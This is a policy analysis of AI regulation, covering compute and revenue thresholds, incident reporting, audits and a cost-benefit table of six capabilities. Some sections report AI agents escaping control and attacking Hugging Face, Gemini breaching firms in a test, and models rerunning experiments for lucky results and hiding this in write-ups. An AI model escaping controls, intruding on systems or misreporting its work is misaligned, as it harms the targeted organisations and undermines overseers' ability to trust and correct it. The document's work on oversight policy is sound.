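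A fixed computing threshold becomes a less reliable guide to risk as training methods improve. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, and better methods cut the amount needed by two thirds each year, a model could reach the same capability a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁶.

| Years later | Calculations needed | Above the California and New York line | Above the EU line |
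|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Within two years a developer could reproduce the capability without coming under the American laws, and within four the model would fall outside the EU's presumption too. This assumes a particular rate of improvement, but any steady rate would eventually give the same result. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

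Meanwhile, more models that pose no unusual danger are exceeding the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded the EU's threshold in April 2025, and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Only two models then exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but the median forecast for 2028 was 81. On that forecast, even if the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers have proposed, it would cover more than twice as many models in 2028 as the current one did in 2025. A regulator with a fixed staff would have less time for each model, and a newly dangerous model might still fall below the threshold.

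Developers can also get around a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that other researchers have identified: adapting a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using more computing power to answer questions. California and New York close part of the gap by counting the computing developers use to adapt a model later. But no threshold law in the study imposes duties based on the computing a model uses while answering, although a model that "thinks" for longer can solve harder problems.

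New York also uses revenue as a stand-in. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, define large developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power. California's law uses the same revenue figure.

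Revenue indicates reasonably well whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a start-up with $2 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the clause that sets fines for failing to report mentions only large developers. A legislature could fix this by also counting money raised or money spent on training.

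The revenue threshold also drifts, but in the opposite direction. Neither law's definition adjusts the $500 million for inflation, so rising prices alone will gradually bring in smaller companies.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events that a judge can later settle, and organisers score their forecasts. The organisers can give more weight to the people and methods with the best records. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the best-known example from 2011 to 2015. Sarma and colleagues report that some forecasters and methods in it were substantially more accurate than the baseline. This is strong evidence that keeping score improves short-range forecasts.

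Accuracy has not been enough to make governments use forecasts. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which people would trade on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it almost as soon as two senators condemned it as betting on terrorism. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. In *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner found its forecasts more accurate than those in the agencies' written reports, but the agencies closed it anyway. Such studies measure accuracy, not whether forecasts changed officials' decisions.

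Sarma and colleagues think decision makers ignore forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what a policy would change. They recommend conditional questions. A panel might put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year at 20% if Congress does nothing and 12% if hospitals must meet a security standard. If such an attack would cost $500 million, the standard would prevent an expected loss of $40 million a year. That amount is the L in the start-now rule, and an ordinary forecast doesn't provide it.

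But nobody can fully score a conditional forecast, because Congress will either pass the standard or not, and the forecast for the other outcome can never be checked. A committee has to base its trust in the panel on the panel's record on other questions.

AI is also hard for good general forecasters to predict. Between 2021 and 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how AI would score on tests such as a set of difficult mathematics problems. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. A government running a forecasting tournament on AI should therefore track specialists and generalists separately, and be ready to change how much weight it gives each group.

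Testing whether a panel's small probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. The earlier example of a three-year lead time depended on whether the yearly chance was nearer 5% or 10%. If events that a panel gives a 5% chance actually happen 10% of the time, a government would need to check about 150 of those forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing the error. A tournament could collect that many in a few years on questions about test scores or product launches, but not on rare disasters.

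### Incident reports and outside audits

A forecast can only cover events that someone thought to ask about. Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody predicted and show how often a known problem occurs. California's reports on driverless taxis did this for remote help, which few legislators would have asked about in 2016.

State laws now apply the idea to advanced AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the same companies, except that New York's law adds a few qualifiers.

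| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

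Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries and no reported loss near $1 billion. Under California's law, the agents' developer would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

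A law that mostly covers catastrophes will produce few reports, and a lack of reports could mean that the models are safe or that companies haven't looked for problems. Aviation regulators learn more because they also collect reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without naming the people involved. A similar system for AI could collect developers' reports of every case in which a model left its test environment or got around a control, whether or not anyone was harmed.

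California and New York may fill part of the gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials can then learn about capabilities before the public can buy them, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. But the summaries are confidential, so legislators may see only what officials choose to pass on. From 2028, New York's officials must publish a yearly report that combines incidents and omits companies' names.

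The fines are also small. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. Damage to reputation may be the stronger penalty, but only if the public hears about the violation. Both laws therefore rely heavily on employees to report problems. California forbids developers to punish staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

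Outside audits can check what AI companies report about themselves. Illinois became the first state to require these audits every year when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require a yearly audit.

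An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises, but if the company wrote them itself, a clean audit may only show that they were easy to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for evidence that its checks were good enough to meet its own safety thresholds, because its framework never mentioned providing such evidence. Reviewers found this just by reading the published framework. State officials could review every framework this way at little cost and use the results to decide what auditors should examine.

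Auditors also need access, skill and independence. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that wider outside review of its risk reports wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations did such work. Illinois's 2028 start date gives some time to train auditors. Williams and Freund suggest that companies could help by promising to hire such reviewers. But a reviewer who depends on a few large developers for income will find it hard to criticise them.

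### Reviews, sunset clauses and powers to amend

Legislators can also plan to correct their mistakes. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless they renew it, a review clause requires a report on how the law is working, and a power to amend lets officials change details without a new statute.

Reviews sometimes lead to repeal but usually lead to smaller changes. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws that forced them to reconsider their agencies. About a dozen had repealed or suspended those laws by 1990. Texas kept its system, under which a commission reviews each of about 130 agencies, usually every twelve years. Since the late 1970s the legislature has abolished roughly forty agencies outright and merged others, while most have survived with amendments.

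Sunset clauses on individual laws have a mixed record. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The remaining two, along with a related power, lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004. An evaluation for the government had found its effects on gun violence too small to measure reliably, but opponents only had to prevent a renewal vote to end the ban. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often laws with sunset clauses lapse.

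Expiry dates seem to favour organised groups. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015, because the companies receiving it lobbied for each renewal. The people a safety rule protects seldom know that it is about to expire. Expiry dates therefore threaten protective laws more than promotional ones, which weakens the case for putting one in every law passed early in a technology's development. A legislature could reserve automatic expiry for subsidies and for technical details likely to age, and require a review and a vote before a core safety duty ends.

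AI laws rely more on reviews and amendments. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without following a formula, which leaves the threshold open to lobbying in either direction. In New York, officials can write regulations and must include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly report. The state's legislators cut the law's fines in March 2026, before companies had to report any incidents under it and nearly two years before the first yearly report is due.

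A review of a computing threshold will be useful only if someone records from the start which models below the threshold showed dangerous capabilities and how many above it did not. Government testers could do this by sampling a few models from each side every year.

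## Which AI capabilities deserve regulatory effort now

Incident reports and audits will take years to produce a useful record, and legislators must decide how to divide their time before then. The start-now rule still helps when the figures are poor, because legislators can use it to see which disagreements would change a decision.

The table applies the rule to six AI capabilities as of December 2026, for a legislature like the US Congress. All the ranges and verdicts are the author's judgments. Each row assumes one particular regulation, described in the assessments below. As before, h is the yearly chance that the harmful capability arrives, T the lead time in years, L the yearly loss the regulation would prevent and K the benefit of waiting a year. Starting now is worthwhile when the expected loss from a year's delay exceeds K. L, K and the expected loss are in millions of dollars. Each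 expected-loss range runs from the value given by the lowest inputs to the value given by the highest.

| Capability | h | T | L | K | Expected loss from a year's delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acting outside their limits | Already here | 1–2 | 30–300 | 5–20 | 30–300 | Act now |
| Help with biological weapons | 10–50% | 1–3 | 10–100 | 10–50 | 2–94 | Build measurement |
| Political persuasion | 5–20% | 1–2 | 5–50 | 10–30 | 0.5–24 | Watch |
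| Automated AI research | 10–40% | 2–4 | 5–200 | 20–100 | 1–184 | Build measurement |
| Chatbots used by children | Already here | 1 | 13–200 | 5–30 | 13–200 | Act now |
| General-purpose humanoid robots | 5–15% | 2–3 | 1–20 | 10–30 | 0.1–9.6 | Leave to existing law |

The verdicts on agents and humanoid robots stay the same across the full range of inputs. The verdict on children's chatbots reverses only if regulation prevents very little harm and waiting is very valuable. The verdict on persuasion would change to "act now" only if most of the inputs were towards the end of their ranges that favours starting now.

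A small change in almost any input would reverse the other two verdicts. At the midpoints of the ranges, a year's delay costs slightly more than it is worth for biological weapons ($36 million against $30 million) and for automated research ($70 million against $60 million). In both cases, a committee would learn more from a better study than from another debate, and it could draft a rule while waiting for the results.

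### Agents acting outside their limits

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In September, the cybersecurity news site The Record reported that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, so the problem extends beyond one developer. Companies already sell agents to businesses, but nobody publishes how many of those agents can reach outside systems.

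AI has also become good at finding software flaws. Publicly recorded flaws get an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

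Because the total is growing fast, that steady share means a fast-growing number of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws between January and June. If attackers had exploited 1.4% of the November total, that would be about 1,400 flaws, some 900 of them exploited in the four and a half months after June.

This calculation is fragile. The public tracker Zero Day Clock keeps the two counts separate because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which adds recorded flaws without adding danger. Direct counts of exploited flaws are a better guide, and they are rising more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's count rose 10% from one half-year to the next. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*), so the monthly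 rate was about two thirds higher in 2026.

Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that better models are, for now, more likely to help defenders. A law restricting the search for flaws would probably do harm, and regulatory effort is better spent on the agents.

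Computer-crime laws punish intentional break-ins, but a developer whose agent breaks into a system during a test may not have intended it. California's reporting law covers only a narrow set of incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation group METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Congress could give a public body these powers, much as it lets the National Transportation Safety Board investigate air crashes.

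The estimate of L starts from the 2024 ransomware attack on the payments firm Change Healthcare, which cost the firm's owner about $3 billion. A regulation would be worth $30 million a year for each percentage point it cut from the yearly chance of an incident on that scale.

Opponents can fairly say that the publicised break-ins happened in tests, that OpenAI let outsiders investigate without a law requiring it, and that nobody reported losses near $3 billion. These are good reasons to limit the law to reporting and investigation, but weaker reasons against having one, since a company that invites investigators can also choose not to. If a year of complete reports showed that agents break out only in tests that set them hacking tasks, and never while working for customers, the case for a new law would mostly disappear.

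### Help with biological weapons

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading chatbots without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

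Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial was likely to detect a difference only if chatbots at least tripled the completion rate. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely than with the internet alone) to 2.62. Chatbot users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

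Chatbots help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from about 5% without chatbots to just over 17% with them, a little more than threefold. The paper's claim that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate is based on a ratio of odds. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, chatbots made no significant difference.

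Newer models may also help more in the laboratory, though the evidence here is Anthropic's assessment of its own models against thresholds it wrote. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

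The regulation in the table would require developers of the strongest models to block dangerous requests and to submit to outside laboratory trials. If a deliberate release of a pathogen would cost $100 billion, a rule that cut its yearly chance by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million to $100 million a year. Waiting also has a substantial benefit, because filters that stop terrorists will sometimes stop vaccine researchers.

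The main argument against measuring first is that models improve faster than anyone can run a trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. A government could shorten the gap by keeping a laboratory and volunteers ready and repeating the trial every year. Each trial would also need more people, about 250 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate.

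If chatbot users in such a trial completed the sequence at twice the rate of the others, Congress should act at once. Two well-sized trials that found no difference would justify giving the subject lower priority. Meanwhile, legislators can work on a law requiring every seller of custom DNA to check its orders and customers. Someone making a virus from scratch generally has to buy custom DNA, with or without AI. The United States introduced such checks in 2024, but only for purchases made with federal research money.

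### Political persuasion

AI persuades better than expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which an AI model or a human tried to change someone's mind. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on British policy questions, compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
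|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. A model held to human speed and length lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

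People took part in these conversations because researchers paid them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

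The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% still never heard it.

This lack of openings, which Velez and colleagues stress, is only part of the explanation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who heard the argument, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people only weakly, even when they hear them.

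The result covers only one topic over eight weeks, and the 1-point estimate has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. An effect at the top of that range would decide many elections. Still, the result suggests that a company would have to persuade openly to have much influence, and open persuasion is easier for users and regulators to notice.

Regulation could ban secret instructions that make an AI push a political view, and require campaigns to disclose when a voter is texting with AI. Rules about political speech invite lawsuits, as the deepfake laws did, so there is more reason to wait here than for most subjects. L is especially uncertain because dollar figures are a poor measure of damage to an election.

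One argument for acting now is that nobody can rerun an election after discovering that a chatbot swung it. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way conversations. Policymakers should therefore track how many voters choose to have these conversations. If one voter in ten had a full conversation with one side's chatbot, and votes moved as much as opinions did in the experiments (about 13 points), the average shift across all voters would be 1.3 points. A survey that found this level of use in the 2028 primaries would be a good reason to act, though the other side's chatbots might cancel much of the effect.

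### Automated AI research

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, its abilities might improve faster than laws could adapt. Two studies from October 2026 reach very different conclusions about how close AI is to doing that work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. On eight research tasks, the study compared how much computing time a model and a human expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of the 24 recruited experts.

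The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores, which measure how far a model got regardless of the computing time it used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The choice of measure greatly affects a forecast. Over fourteen months, a quantity that doubles every three months grows about 25-fold, while one that doubles every 14.6 months roughly doubles. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved forward by more than a year and a half.

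The other study used a more open-ended task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gains after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced better numbers, and they largely hid this in their write-ups.

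These results are compatible. TasteVal's tasks give quick, clear scores, and its designers acknowledge that this may overstate progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of most tests in this field. Models seem very good at improving a known score and much worse at finding something new. Epoch's finding about the write-ups means people still have to check the work.

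Both studies also tested models that developers have since surpassed. FutureSearch estimates that there is about a 30% chance that a developer will report crossing a threshold for automated research by late 2027, or roughly 25% a year. That rate is near the middle of the range in the table. The loss a regulation could prevent is the least certain figure in the table, because nobody has measured any harm so far or knows which rule would reduce it.

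For now, the useful step is to make developers report how much of their research is done by AI. They could give the share of experiments that models design, the share of computing time that models allocate, and the hours people spend checking the results. California already requires summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, and New York will from January 2027, so either state could require these figures in the same filing.

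Measurement alone may be too slow, because if efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a regulation that takes two years to introduce would arrive eight doublings later. A committee that takes this seriously should now draft a power to inspect developers' internal use of AI, even if it never brings the power into force. Going further would be justified if the final scores began improving much faster, or if a model independently matched most of the gain from an unseen human method and reported its results honestly. If the final scores keep improving at their old pace through 2027, a committee could reasonably lower h.

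### Chatbots used by children

Far more people use chatbots than any other capability in the table. A late-2025 Pew Research Center survey found that about two thirds of American teenagers used them, and nearly three in ten used them daily.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, and says it has built strong protections for different ages.

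A lawsuit can show what a chatbot told a particular child, but seldom what would have happened without the chatbot, because a child in distress may turn to one for the same reasons that put the child at risk. Surveys are also unlikely to settle whether chatbots cause harm. If 13 million American teenagers use chatbots and one in 10,000 comes to serious harm, that is 1,300 teenagers, but a survey of 10,000 users would find only one case on average.

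Research on learning is also thin, even though learning is easier to test. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

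Legislators can still reasonably act without an answer, because a narrow regulation costs little and is easy to reverse. It could require chatbot companies to direct users who talk about suicide to human help, test that response before each release, and keep anonymised records that independent researchers can study. The US transport department values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the range for L is equivalent to preventing between one and about fifteen deaths a year.

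The courts are a slow way to do this job, because lawsuits take years and begin after the harm. Still, the lawsuits may force OpenAI to release internal documents, and a large award would change the whole industry's behaviour. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, already requires a plan for conversations about suicide. A rule could also do damage if companies reacted by cutting off frightened teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. That risk is a reason to require companies to test their chatbots' responses but leave the wording open.

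The records would show whether the rule works. If companies introduced the response at different times, researchers could compare users who had it with those who didn't, much as economists did when Facebook reached colleges at different dates. If the response made no difference, that would be a good reason to repeal the rule. Evidence that long daily use itself harms ordinary teenagers would support stronger measures, such as limits on features that keep them talking.

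### General-purpose humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have improved quickly, but most of the evidence comes from demonstrations. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz, a real humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

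A robot that fails at each step 4% of the time may be impressive in a trial, but it would be frustrating at home because it would finish a ten-step dinner without a mistake only about two times in three. Few humanoid robots are in use so far. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, while factories install more than 500,000 ordinary industrial robots a year.

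Nearly all the current danger from robots is to workers and researchers, and workplace safety law already covers workers. Product liability and recall powers apply to robots sold to households. From January 2027, the European Union's new machinery rules will also cover some safety components that use machine learning. A separate licensing law would add little, and it might lock in a design before manufacturers have settled basic questions, such as whether household robots should have legs.

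One argument for regulating humanoid robots sooner is that software can change their abilities overnight, so a slow start in factories may not predict how fast they spread later. A heavy robot could also injure a toddler by falling over, however capable its software is, and homes have no safety inspector. But those hazards mostly call for product standards, which existing regulators can write without a new law. It would be reasonable to review those regulators' powers once about 10,000 humanoids are working in American homes. Legislators who remember the early laws on self-driving cars may prefer to wait for evidence of adoption before writing rules.

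### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Agents and automated research feature in warnings about catastrophe, while chatbots used by children are already causing harm. Many people who work on one set of problems think the other takes attention that should be theirs. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and disinformation, though it would not rule catastrophe out.

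The opposite complaint is that committees neglect unfamiliar harms because victims, lawsuits and existing agencies draw their attention to problems they already understand. The state committees' reports on AI fit this account, since they often discussed bias and never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, but the committees' narrow remits could explain the pattern equally well.

The best experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the concerns of the public. In 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were shown news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, or were put in a control group that saw no headlines. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently make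 them less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

In the second of the three studies, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just outside the usual standard for significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the third and largest study. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right to find no consistent sign of distraction, but their experiments tested what people felt after reading five headlines. Even if a committee's members worry about both kinds of harm, a hearing on one takes time that could have gone to the other.

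The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI danger tends to increase concern about others. This is plausible while total attention to AI is growing. AI's share of parliamentary speeches rose by about 60% between 2023 and early 2026, so an AI topic could have lost more than a third of its share of AI speeches and still received as much of parliament's time as before.

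Legislatures have also addressed both catastrophic risks and more immediate harms. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from advanced models, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. The Senate subcommittee that heard warnings about AGI in 2023 held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes the following year. Attention to one kind of risk therefore doesn't inevitably displace attention to the other, though we can't tell from these examples which bills staff set aside.

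Nobody seems to have tested directly whether attention to catastrophic AI risks displaces attention to discrimination and fraud, or the reverse. Researchers could use the archive of federal AI documents, which records dates and subjects, to check whether documents on one subject fall below their usual trend after a surge in documents on the other. A committee could get a better answer about itself by logging staff hours by subject. The log would also show whether bills on building AI faster are taking time from both.
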